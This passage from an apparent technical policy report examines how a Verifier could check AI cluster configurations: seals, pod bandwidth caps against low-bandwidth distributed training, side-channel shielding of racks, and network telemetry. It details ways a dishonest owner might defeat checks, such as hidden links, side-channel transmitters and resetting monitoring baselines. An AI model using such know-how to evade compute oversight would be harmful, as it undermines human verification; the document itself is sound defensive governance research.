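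The strength of the rehearsal argument depends on how often the secret method leaves a visible trace. If it does so on one tray in a hundred, an owner who used it on 500 trays would have a 99 percent chance of leaving at least one trace, which inspectors could find by examining every tray. Petrie and Aarne similarly say that even imperfect seals would be hard to defeat across much of a data center. But if practice has produced a method that leaves no trace, examining more seals doesn't help, and the Verifier needs a different kind of evidence, such as footage of who went near the trays.

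The two camps agree more about present technology than their proposals suggest. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably break into the best enclosures available today, and that nobody knows what this would cost them per device. For tamper evidence, they would themselves adopt the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring. They also accept that physical defenses are much harder to prove secure than software.

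They hope to make up for this with joint design and testing. Rival blocs could build enclosures that fit one inside the other, so that an intruder would have to defeat both, or each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. The blocs would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and trigger the self-disabling mechanism to check that it works. If 1,000 compromised devices had been slipped into production, sampling at that rate would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one in the sample. That should deter a covert adversary if the tests can recognize a compromised device.

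Cankaya has the better case at present for the claims about a cluster's configuration. Seals, cameras and guards already exist, and each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. They also work well against a covert adversary, who has to get past all of them every time. They do not work against an owner who stops cooperating. Petrie and colleagues are right that the response to such an owner has to be in the hardware, although no enclosure yet provides it for AI chips at the scale of a cluster.

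## Limits on bandwidth between a cluster and the outside

Inspectors can check a cluster's boundary to identify the links that leave it. Two proposals would also limit how much data can cross the boundary, so that the chips inside can't be used in a larger training run. Whether either would work depends on how much communication training requires, and recent experiments have greatly reduced that amount.

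### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposes the fixed set, in which the supplier assembles chips into a group called a pod and authorizes each chip to exchange data at high speed only with the others in the pod. All other data reaches the pod through a connection with very little bandwidth. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a protected circuit in the hardware would certify the links, and each chip would test for altered firmware and added chips and stop working if it detected either.

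The adjustable cap limits how many partners each chip accepts, without predefining a group. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identity before they exchange data. Only a trusted party, such as a regulator, can raise the cap. If that party lowers it, the chips cut back their connections at their next periodic check. In the flexHEG design, where a small processor checks how each chip is used, Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states hold the power to change the rules. A chip would stop working if it went too long without an update, perhaps three months, so a lower cap could take that long to reach every chip.

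Limiting which chips each chip can link to directly does not by itself limit the size of the cluster, because chips can relay data. In Google's TPU machines, each chip has direct links to only a few neighbors, yet 4,096 chips work together. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches also detect only the devices attached to them. Management software can detect more of the network, but the Prover runs it. One possible solution is to encrypt the links and give keys only to permitted chips.

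Broken chips are a bigger problem for the fixed set. At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, a pod of 576 GPUs would have about 52 GPU faults a year, and replacement chips would not be on the pod's list. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone could update the list securely. The pod could include spare chips from the start, but spares cost money and the Verifier must count them as capacity. Under an adjustable cap, a new chip with a valid identity can take the broken one's place. The other chips must first drop the broken one from their count, or repairs will gradually use up the allowance.

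In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga suggests fixed sets and bandwidth limits as features that could qualify a chipmaker for easier exports. Under American rules from January 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 NVIDIA H100 chips a year without a license. Burga would cut this to 200 in the less trusted of these countries but keep the higher figure for chips with approved security features. The offer would exclude China and Russia, since a determined state might defeat the features.

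A Verifier could build a cruder fixed set without new chips, using a sealed rack, a verified boundary and one slow link to the outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI labs from the most capable states, proposes a similar physical limit on data leaving the enclosures that hold a model's parameters. The limit is meant to stop thieves from copying the model, but it could also restrict joint training.

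O'Gara and colleagues list both the size of a pod and its outside bandwidth as open questions.

### How much bandwidth joint training needs

Pods that each train a copy of the same model have to exchange updates. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, an update is 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and about seven years at 5 kilobits per second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the pods exchange updates after every step, even the faster link would slow training more than a hundredfold.

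The pods don't have to exchange updates that often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each group of chips train alone for many steps and then combines the accumulated changes. The average bandwidth this takes, in each direction, is

bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter / (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

With one exchange every 500 ten-second steps, the pods have 5,000 seconds to send the 140 gigabytes:

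70 × 10^9 × 16 / (500 × 10) = 224 million bits per second

A link of about 224 megabits per second (Mb/s) is therefore enough, as long as data can flow while the chips keep computing. The required bandwidth rises with model size and with chip speed, because faster chips finish their steps sooner. It falls if the pods wait longer between exchanges or compress their updates.

### Training across distant sites

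*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers have already trained several leading models on chips in more than one data center. They have a strong reason to continue, since one location often can't supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that large training runs don't need one continuous site, contrary to the common view, and describes how smaller data centers on different power grids could act as a single cluster.

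Recent experiments show that a model can be trained across distant sites over slow links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States, about as fast as with all the groups in the same data center. Conventional training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), a summary for Google DeepMind's website, gives the speed of the connections as 2 to 5 Gb/s.

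That trial measured speed. The team compared quality using models of up to nine billion parameters. At that size, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 percent on text tests and 55.3 percent on image tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 percent for conventional training. The team also simulated training a five-billion-parameter model across eight sites with one-second steps. Keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time required 198 Gb/s with conventional training and 0.84 Gb/s with Decoupled DiLoCo. The 0.84 Gb/s figure assumes updates of 4 bits per parameter. In a test on a smaller model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the prediction error by 0.09 percent, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

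A different kind of compression gets well below 4 bits per parameter. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, with up to 20 participants contributing at a time. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. From every 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits each, and carried the remainder over to its next update. Including the data that identifies each change's position, this comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes per update.

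Each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier ten-billion-parameter model trained over the internet. Lidin and colleagues say no node exceeded 500 Mb/s for downloads or 110 Mb/s for uploads. These limits probably apply to each GPU, because a whole participant would need about 4.5 Gb/s to collect 20 updates in 70 seconds. Averaged over the whole round, a participant used much less bandwidth, receiving about 250 Mb/s and sending 12 Mb/s.

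The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 80.6 percent against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' data and training recipes differed, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. The comparison suggests that slow links didn't greatly harm the model, but it can't rule out a modest loss.

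All these runs were small compared with those of leading developers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest internet-trained models before Covenant-72B had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models, and that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on such a gap. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. This is about 200 times less than the threshold of 10^26 operations in the former US reporting rule.

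The gap is reassuring about volunteers, because they have few chips, but much less so about a Prover with hundreds of pods, who already has the chips and lacks only the bandwidth between pods.

### Limits in gigabits and in kilobits

The table applies the formula to a model of 70 billion parameters with ten-second steps. The last column uses Covenant-72B's compression.

| Exchange of updates | 16 bits per parameter | 4 bits per parameter | 0.22 bits per parameter |
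|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 112 Gb/s | 28 Gb/s | 1.5 Gb/s |
| Every 30 steps | 3.7 Gb/s | 930 Mb/s | 51 Mb/s |
| Every 500 steps | 224 Mb/s | 56 Mb/s | 3 Mb/s |

A pod limit set in gigabits per second no longer keeps pods from training together, although it makes joint training harder. A limit of 1 Gb/s, which is 1/200 of the minimum uplink that NVIDIA recommended for a SuperPOD, would prevent exchanges after every step and uncompressed exchanges every 30 steps. It would still allow the other five combinations in the table. Covenant-72B's method would use about a twentieth of that limit, and even a trillion-parameter model would need only about 730 Mb/s with the same method.

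A limit of 5 kb/s would still make it impractical to train a model across several clusters. The lowest bandwidth in the table is 600 times higher, and that figure combines Covenant-72B's compression with a much longer interval between updates than that project used. Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, and they say that INTELLECT-1's interval of 100 steps reduced performance somewhat. At 5 kb/s, sending a single compressed update would take 35 days, so a 100-day run would have time for two exchanges, compared with roughly 5,000 for Covenant-72B.

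Better training methods could shrink even a 600-fold margin. The method used to train Covenant-72B already needs about 2,000 times less bandwidth than exchanging uncompressed data after every step. Nobody knows how far compression can go. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fiber and found that a tiny model needed 5 bits per value when trained to completion. For a language model with 70 million parameters, 1 bit was enough, but only in the early part of training. Reddy says the missing measurement is how many bits a language model needs late in training.

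Reddy's tiny model also lost only about 1 percent in quality when 2 percent of the exchanges failed to arrive. Brief interruptions of a link are thus a weak obstacle, and a Verifier would do better to limit the total data that crosses the boundary in a day or a month than to rely on them.

A pod should also be too small to break the rule alone. At their rated speed, 128 Blackwell-generation GPUs would need about two and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Small pods make joint training harder because a large run has to combine more of them. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues doubled the number of groups from eight to 16, a two-billion-parameter model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6 percent. Its text results hardly changed, and the team expects larger models and longer training to reduce the drop.

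A developer would need 128 pods of 72 GPUs to match a cluster of 9,216 GPUs, which is several times more groups than any of these experiments used. Small pods may therefore provide some protection even with a generous bandwidth limit, though a developer could find a way around this at any time. A 72-GPU rack seems a reasonable pod, because its fast copper links normally end at the rack and an honest owner can do a lot of useful work inside it. Pods too small to hold a full copy of a model would have to communicate at every step, but Covenant-72B's participants needed only eight GPUs for a copy, and few honest owners would want a pod smaller than that.

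### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference, the use of a finished model, needs far less communication between pods than training does, because each pod can hold its own copy of the model and answer different requests. Only the requests and answers cross the boundary. A token takes about 18 bits with a vocabulary the size of Covenant-72B's, so a 1 Gb/s link could carry 55 million tokens per second, more than enough for a pod that serves the public. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) addresses the harder case of spreading inference itself across machines joined by the internet.

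A 5 kb/s link could carry about 280 tokens per second, which would rule out most commercial services but still allow 24 million tokens a day. A pod could work on long research problems internally and send out only the results. The owner would have to load the model before the limit took effect, because sending it through the link would take seven years, as long as an uncompressed update.

Reinforcement learning falls between training and inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Making the attempts is a form of inference, so separate pods can do it and send the text to a central pod for training. If the separate pods produce a million attempts a day of 10,000 tokens each, and the central pod returns an updated model once a day, the attempts take about 2 Mb/s in total and the returned model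 takes 13 Mb/s for each pod, without compression.

In this arrangement most of the data flows into the pods. A limit on outbound data alone could prevent ordinary joint training, where every pod must send large updates, but would hardly affect pods that send only text. How well reinforcement learning works with such infrequent exchanges is less certain. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limit may make training across sites infeasible. They mention reinforcement learning with a daily exchange on physical storage as a possible exception, but call it speculative.

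Their example also shows that a bandwidth limit has to cover more than cables. A drive that carries 140 gigabytes out of a building once a day moves as much data as a 13 Mb/s link, which is 2,600 times a limit of 5 kb/s.

### How much leakage each rule can tolerate

How strictly a Verifier must test the isolation claim depends on the rule's purpose. The rough figures in the table come from the calculations above.

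| Purpose of the rule | Undeclared outside bandwidth it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Showing that nobody has diverted exported chips | Any amount |
| Lighter checks for owners with few chips | About 1 Gb/s |
| Complete reports on training runs | About 1 Mb/s |
| Preventing pods from training together | A few kb/s |
| Restricting inference or reinforcement learning | Bandwidth is the wrong thing to limit |

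The Verifier can use lighter checks on small clusters, and tolerate a lot of leakage, only if it adds up all the chips that each owner has. Lighter checks are reasonable for a university with 128 GPUs, but not for a company with a hundred clusters of that size, which could train one model on all of them over links with modest bandwidth.

A reporting rule can allow clusters to train together if the owner declares the links between them, because the Verifier can then ask for an account of everything those clusters computed. Only undeclared links are a problem, and below about 1 Mb/s they are too slow for any combination in the table. The regulator can lower this figure if methods improve, but a pod limit built into hardware has to last for the life of the chips, so it needs the much larger margin of a kilobit limit.

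For inference and reinforcement learning, a pod's size still limits how much it can do alone, but isolating pods does little to stop many of them from working on the same project. A rule on these uses would need evidence about what the chips compute.

The stricter limits require much more thorough physical checks. To enforce a gigabit limit, inspectors mainly need to find extra high-speed network cables. Under a limit of 5 kb/s, a single management cable running at 1 Gb/s carries 200,000 times the allowed rate. An undeclared compute link of 400 Gb/s could carry the pod's entire allowance for 100 days in about a tenth of a second, so even a brief connection would be a serious violation. Radio signals and other paths that are much too slow to matter under a gigabit limit also become important.

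## Shielding against paths that are not cables

Even if inspectors trace every cable in a pod and find no undeclared link, the pod may not be isolated. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and puts small electrical signals on its power lines, and a hidden device could send data as sound or vibration. Engineers call these unintended paths side channels, and intelligence agencies have worried about them for decades. As MIRI recounts, Wim van Eck showed publicly in 1985 that a receiver in a van outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its stray radio waves.

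MIRI's May 2026 study collects experiments and estimates on how much data each path could carry. The table gives rough orders of magnitude and the main defenses MIRI proposes.

| Path | Possible rate | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 100 kb/s | Metal enclosure, added noise |
| Sound in air | 100 kb/s | Metal enclosure, inspections |
| Vibration in metal | 10 Mb/s | Air gaps, soft mountings |
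| Coolant and its pipes | 100 kb/s to several Mb/s | Breaks in the water, electrical grounding |
| Power lines | Several Mb/s | Filters, added noise |
| Magnetic fields through metal | Up to 100 b/s | None needed |

Most of the experiments covered a few centimeters or meters under good conditions, so data rates in a working data hall would probably be lower. Even the fastest path in the table is about 40,000 times slower than a single 400 Gb/s compute cable, so cable checks come first. None of these paths matters under a pod limit of 1 Gb/s, but all except magnetic fields matter under the limit of a few kilobits per second that would keep pods from training together.

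If time is short, MIRI would start with radio signals and power lines, because ordinary computer parts can leak data through them without any hidden hardware.

### The Shannon-Hartley law

A Verifier can't know every technique that a capable state might use. The Shannon-Hartley law helps because it limits all of them at once. It gives the highest rate at which any transmitter can send data reliably through a noisy channel:

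C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S* and *N* are the signal power and noise power at the receiver. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the logarithm equals 1, and a band 10 kilohertz wide can carry at most 10 kb/s. If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, the maximum rises to about 67 kb/s.

Engineers normally use the law to find out how much a link can carry. The Verifier instead chooses the highest *C* it can tolerate and works out how weak the signal has to be. Suppose it wants to hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kb/s. Then

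log₂(1 + S/N) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000001

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069

The noise therefore has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, which is about 62 decibels (dB). Each 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 60 dB is a factor of a million.

Successive reductions in decibels add up. Suppose an enclosure weakens a signal by 40 dB, and the Verifier adds noise 30 dB stronger than the strongest signal its sensors and inspectors would miss. An undetected signal is then at least 70 dB weaker than the noise, which leaves at most 144 b/s in the same band.

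MIRI's formula combines the two reductions in this way. The formula is right for a signal between two pods that each have their own noise source, which is the case that matters most for joint training. It is too optimistic for a receiver elsewhere, because a metal box weakens both the signal and the noise made inside it.

For very weak signals, the law is close to *C* = 1.44 × *B* × *S*/*N*. If the noise is equally strong at every frequency, a band twice as wide contains twice as much noise, so *B* cancels out. A transmitter with fixed total power then gains nothing by using more frequencies. The Verifier still has to make sure its noise covers every frequency the transmitter could use.

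The law also explains why MIRI leaves out magnetic fields. Only slowly changing fields get through thick metal, so the bandwidth *B* is tiny and the rate stays low without any countermeasure.

### MIRI's design for an eight-rack unit

The design surrounds a scalable unit of eight NVIDIA racks (576 GPUs) and would fit around equipment already in place. It relies on several fairly cheap layers instead of one excellent barrier. Some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, a US National Security Agency specification, weaken radio signals by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. But the eight racks draw nearly a megawatt and need large openings for cables and cooling, so that figure would be hard to reach with an enclosure around them.

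MIRI proposes an enclosure of sheet metal on at least five sides, with more sheets between the racks. A millimeter of steel absorbs practically all radio waves at the frequencies of most concern and reflects nearly all airborne sound, so the weak points are the doors and openings. Cables, pipes and air would pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends, which radio waves and ultrasound don't easily follow.

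Inside the enclosure, a transmitter would direct jamming noise at the racks, and a shielded antenna behind it would monitor for radio signals that shouldn't be there. The noise need not drown out those signals at the antenna, because the Verifier knows exactly what noise it is making and can subtract it. According to MIRI, ordinary radios have already reduced noise by 39 dB this way, a factor of about 8,000. The Verifier could also switch off the noise at unpredictable moments and listen. MIRI does not examine whether such jamming would be legal, but suggests that the enclosure might help by keeping the noise inside.

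Power cables are harder to protect because a filter has to let through the 50 or 60 hertz of the electricity supply, and commercial filters typically leave a band of several kilohertz open above that. By MIRI's calculation, a band of 10 kilohertz with equal signal and noise could carry 10 kb/s on each cable. The unit's 64 power cables could therefore carry 640 kb/s in total, which is 128 times a limit of 5 kb/s. MIRI expects added noise and listening devices to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 b/s each, the 64 cables could still carry 3.2 kb/s together, so the Verifier has to set its limit for the whole enclosure and divide it among all the paths.

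Leaving air between the racks and putting soft mountings under them would block most vibration. Coolant is harder to isolate because the water runs continuously through the wall and can carry both sound and electrical signals. MIRI proposes a transparent tank in which the water falls through air, so that no unbroken column of water leads outside. Grounding the water and the metal pipes to the enclosure would address the electrical signals.

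Permitted optical fibers can also carry a hidden signal, for example in properties of the light that an ordinary receiver ignores. A device under the Verifier's control would remove this signal by receiving the light, converting it to an electrical signal and sending the data on with new light. A pod that only answers users' requests would need a few of these devices, while one that takes part in a larger training run would need hundreds, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers.

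Retransmitting a signal with new light does not remove messages hidden in the data or its timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that also deals with timing and with spare fields in network packets. The paper assumes that someone else is monitoring the site and does not address secret communication devices, so the rest of the cluster would still need shielding.

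Inspectors would have to check all these defenses regularly. To test an enclosure, they could switch on the noise source and measure how much escapes. They could embed a filter in clear resin with reflective particles, much like the lacquer seals, so that any later tampering would show. MIRI suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if anyone drilled up from below.

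Inspectors would also look for hidden transmitters. AI servers have no legitimate use for an ultrasonic transmitter, so finding one would be much stronger evidence of cheating than an odd meter reading or a sensor alarm.

### What the cost estimate leaves out

MIRI estimates that the shielding parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight-rack unit. At $4 million per rack, the racks cost $32 million, so the shielding would add about 0.1 to 0.5 percent to that. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 174 such units and would need $6 million to $26 million of parts. Cankaya, who also wrote the MIRI study, later set a target for the cost of all verification equipment of under 10 percent of the cost of the hardware, and ideally under 1 percent. The shielding parts are well within that target.

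The steel would cost only a few hundred dollars per unit before fabrication. MIRI expects power filters, and perhaps the radio equipment, to account for most of the total. The filters are also the main reason the range is so wide. Manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order, but the estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide.

The estimate covers only parts. Guards, inspectors, installation and teardowns would cost extra. Taking apart ten racks would put about $40 million of hardware at risk, which is more than the shielding for the entire 100,000-GPU site would cost.

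Shielding would also complicate repairs. A unit of this size would have a fault about every four days, so technicians would often have to open the enclosure, which shields poorly with its door open. The owner could save up repairs and do several at once, or stop the whole unit while the door is open, but either would waste computing time. The Verifier could instead rely on cameras and sensors during repairs, which would disrupt the owner less but give weaker assurance.

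### Three weeks of reading and no prototype

MIRI's conclusion that a Verifier could hold leakage to kilobits per second is an informed expectation, based on a three-week study of published research that involved no building or testing. According to the study, parties to an agreement would probably want a prototype, and a team trying to defeat it, before they trusted the design.

The physical law is the most reliable part of the argument. It is much less certain how far a cheap enclosure with doors, pipes and cables would weaken a signal, because that depends on how well people build and maintain the enclosure. MIRI also means its list of paths to be complete, which it admits is a strong claim and invites others to challenge. A missing path could make blocking all the others ineffective.

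No one appears to have tested the design since. A later working paper by Cankaya still lists several open problems: demonstrating the noise-and-listening method, developing affordable filters, designing enclosures suitable for mass production, and adversarial testing. Cankaya considers the demonstration fairly easy for electrical engineers to take on, since it needs mostly household electronics.

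Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned 18-month trial that would partly address this problem. Lucid, which develops verification technology, would install its system on two servers with eight GPUs each at a government-funded institute. The institute would then try to defeat the system, including through side channels, and the results would be made public even if they were bad. The trial would test Lucid's own system rather than MIRI's enclosure, and Lucid concedes that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators. Lucid also reports that Amodo, an engineering firm, rates the field's progress on physical security and audits as "not on track".

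Published criticism has mostly concerned other parts of Cankaya's system. A reader of Cankaya's working paper raised the problem of false alarms from software that reviews AI models' output. Radio sensors would have the same problem, as cameras do. If each of 174 units had one false sensor alarm a month, the site would have nearly six a day. Nobody has measured the rate in a hall full of AI servers, and MIRI's study gives no estimate.

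MIRI would also keep the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that a Prover could never be sure what they would miss. This might deter a covert adversary, but an owner worried about spying will want to know exactly what the sensors can pick up. In Cankaya's later paper, both sides check that the sensors behave as specified. That seems more realistic between rival states, though it gives up some deterrence.

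### When the owner is the suspect

Governments have long shielded rooms to protect secrets, and Thiergart and colleagues apply the same methods to AI in the SL5 draft standard of March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to withstand a state that assigns the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to stealing a model. They would place the systems that handle the model's parameters in shielded racks that meet the NSA 94-106 specification. The surrounding rooms would follow US rules for facilities that hold intelligence secrets, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, conditioned power and no wireless devices. The draft combines these barriers with a limit on outgoing data.

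These measures are designed for an owner who wants to keep data in. A Verifier suspects the owner may want to leak it, so it can rely only on measures that work without the owner's cooperation.

| Measure in the SL5 draft | Value when the owner is the suspect |
|---|---|
| Shielded racks and rooms | High, once the Verifier has tested them and can test them again |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | High, if the Verifier controls the device |
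| Double-door entrances | Useful, if the Verifier has a guard or camera there |
| Vetted staff who work in pairs | Low, unless the Verifier chooses one of each pair |
| Encrypted links between sites | None for isolation, because the owner has the keys |
| Certification by the owner's security chief | None |

Metal weakens a signal equally well whoever owns it, so shielding keeps most of its value when the cluster's owner is the suspect. But the task is harder, because standard shielding mainly has to contain the faint signals that equipment gives off by accident, while a dishonest owner could install a transmitter designed to be picked up outside. MIRI therefore supplements the shielding with noise, sensors and searches for hidden devices.

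The Verifier can tolerate more leakage than a room that protects encryption keys. At 5 kb/s, a thief could receive a 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second, so such a room has to leak almost nothing. Training across pods requires far more data than a key contains. Cankaya makes a similar comparison and concludes that existing secure rooms leak much less than a Verifier could tolerate, but are unsuitable for rapid installation on a large scale.

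The bandwidth limit needs more changes before a Verifier could use it. The SL5 draft limits only outgoing data, but a rule against joint training would probably limit both directions. The draft also lets owners move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, which a Verifier would have to count as links. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set the limit or decided whether the racks must meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one. They also ask whether certification by the owner provides meaningful assurance even against thieves.

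Shielding can also protect the Prover from the Verifier. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring equipment could leak an owner's secrets through wires or electromagnetic waves, and that blocking the waves may require a large metal enclosure called a Faraday cage. In Cankaya's system, the computers that examine samples of the owner's data would need the strictest isolation, because even a few leaked bits could matter. These computers might fill only three racks, so they would be much easier to guard closely than a whole data center.

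The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to make that level of security possible by 2028 or 2029 and says that companies must plan the buildings years ahead, whereas MIRI's enclosure is meant for equipment already in use. A company that builds to the SL5 standard to keep out spies would have much of the necessary shielding before any agreement existed. The Verifier would then need the right to test the walls, control the bandwidth limiter and install its own sensors. The draft bans conferencing cameras and microphones from these rooms, so the Verifier's equipment would probably need an exception.

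## Telemetry on interconnect topology

Devices in a cluster report measurements of themselves and their links, called telemetry. Owners collect telemetry to find faults, and a Verifier could use it to learn of a changed link within minutes instead of at the next inspection.

### How software maps a cluster

A network card or switch detects only the devices attached to it, so software has to assemble the map from many local reports. On Ethernet networks, devices usually exchange these reports through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP). Each port regularly sends its name and its device's name to the device at the other end of the cable. If switch 1 reports that its port 5 leads to server B, and server B reports a cable to port 5 of switch 1, the software adds a link between them to the map. Every working link should therefore appear in two reports, one from each end.

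InfiniBand, the network between racks in many NVIDIA clusters, relies on a program called the subnet manager to map the network. According to *Fabric Initialization*, a technical guide from Misguided Engineering, the program starts with the devices directly attached to one machine, then finds the neighbors of each switch it discovers. The switches have no forwarding instructions yet, so each query carries a list of the ports it must pass through. NVIDIA's subnet manager repeats the scan occasionally to pick up changes. A standard command can write the map to a file, which lists the devices, links, port numbers and device identifiers, according to Oracle's manual.

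A map made from telemetry shows where data can go at that moment. If the owner can rearrange links in software, as Google does with its optical switches, the map could show the current arrangement, which inspectors can't learn by tracing the cables.

### What the tools record

O'Gara and colleagues name three NVIDIA programs that already give operators detailed information about a cluster's configuration: UFM, DCGM and NCCL. A fourth program, PTM, checks Ethernet cabling.

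| Program | What it covers | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| UFM (Unified Fabric Manager) | InfiniBand network | Devices, links, speeds, errors, and changes from a baseline |
| DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) | GPUs and the NVLink connections between them | State of each port, errors and traffic totals |
| NCCL (Collective Communications Library) | GPUs working on one job | How those GPUs can reach one another |
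| PTM (Prescriptive Topology Manager) | Ethernet network | Whether each planned cable leads to the right neighbor |

UFM is closest to what a Verifier needs. It compares the current network with a stored "master" map and lists every device and link that has appeared or disappeared. In the examples in NVIDIA's *Topology Compare REST API*, the comparisons are five minutes apart, and one report flags three "unplanned" devices as critical. In five minutes, an undeclared 400 Gb/s link can carry 15 terabytes, or more than 100 uncompressed updates of a 70-billion-parameter model. A Verifier would therefore also want a report whenever a link changes. NVIDIA's *Prescriptive Topology Manager* describes a check that runs at every link change.

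UFM can identify individual cables. NVIDIA's list of UFM events includes a new cable, a known cable in a new location, two cables with the same identity, two devices with the same identifier, and links that run below their best speed or width.

DCGM shows whether each NVLink port is up, down or disabled, but NVIDIA's *Topology and NVLink* cautions that this status describes a single moment and doesn't establish whether the port should be in use. A disabled port can be a normal part of the design. A Verifier should still record it much as inspectors record an empty port, because it could later become active.

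All these programs help engineers keep a network running, so they are most sensitive to lost connections. For example, Facebook Research publishes an automated check that raises a critical alert if any NVLink connection is down or disabled. A Verifier worries more about new connections. By default, UFM classifies a lost link as a warning and a new cable as information, and a Verifier would probably reverse the two classifications.

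Clusters with equipment from several manufacturers are harder to map. O'Gara and colleagues note that each manufacturer may have its own management tools, and doubt that anyone could adapt these tools to every combination of hardware.

### Three graphs of one cluster

Consider a smaller version of the earlier cluster of 16 servers in two separate groups. An owner has four servers, A to D. Servers A and B connect to switch 1, servers C and D connect to switch 2, and the owner declares no link between the switches. Inspectors trace the cables on June 1 and find what the owner declared. On June 10 the Verifier receives a map built from the devices' own reports.

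| Link | Declared | Found by inspectors, June 1 | Reported by devices, June 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to switch 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B to switch 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C to switch 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D to switch 2 | Yes | Yes | Active link, but no name from the far end |
| Switch 1 to switch 2 | No | No | Yes |

Server B's link is missing, which may mean that the cable or its transceiver has failed or that the server is off. Faults like these are common. A missing link makes the cluster smaller, so it does not by itself break a cap on cluster size. However, the map no longer shows where server B is or what it connects to. If the owner has promised that no chips will leave the site, the Verifier should ask to see the server or the repair record.

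The extra link between the switches is the most serious finding. It joins the two groups into one machine, so the wiring claim is false. Either someone added the cable after June 1, which makes the constancy claim false too, or the inspectors missed it. If both switches report the link, a reporting error is unlikely, and the owner has no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself. But the graph doesn't show why the link is there. A technician might have plugged a cable into the wrong port. The Verifier would need traffic records to find out whether the two groups had trained a model together.

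No report has arrived from server D. Switch 2 has an active link to a powered device but has received no name for it, so the device could be D with its discovery software off, or another machine. NVIDIA's cabling check marks a port "N/A" if it receives no name, whether because the link is down, the cable is unplugged or the neighbor isn't sending reports. One of the program's display options omits these ports. A Verifier needs the full list and should treat "N/A" as unresolved until someone has looked at the device.

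Even if the three graphs agree, they could all omit a link, for example if server A had a second network card with a cable that inspectors had overlooked. NVIDIA's check compares the names of devices and ports, and administrators choose the device names, so a different server would pass if it were named "B".

### When the Prover runs the software

O'Gara and colleagues consider management software the easiest option if the owner is friendly. They are unsure whether a regulator could rely on it to enforce restrictions without making tampering easy. The Prover controls both the software and the machines it runs on, and even the default settings are designed for an honest operator.

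According to NVIDIA's *Topology Compare Tab*, UFM adopts the latest map of the network as its baseline when it starts, and the operator can replace that baseline at any time. A report of "no differences" therefore shows only that the network matches whatever the operator last accepted. The Verifier should make its own baseline from a cable inspection and keep a copy. UFM can already compare the network with a map from an outside file, so this would need little new software.

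A Verifier can also mistake missing data for a passing result. Meta's NVLink check returns "OK" both when every link passes and when someone has turned the check off. This suits an engineer who wants to silence a faulty test, but a Verifier needs different results for "passed" and "did not run". UFM records when an operator disables its monitoring history, but the operator holds that record too. The Prover could send a hash commitment to each report, as proposed for camera footage, but the commitments would not show whether the reports were true when the software produced them.

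The hardest problem is a network that the software doesn't cover. NVIDIA's subnet manager works through one port and ignores any networks on the machine's other ports. This is normal, but it means that even a perfect map of the compute network in the 16-server cluster would omit 128 of the 384 connections at the servers. The Verifier can ask for maps of the other declared networks, but an undeclared network may have no map, so inspectors have to look for it by examining ports and cables.

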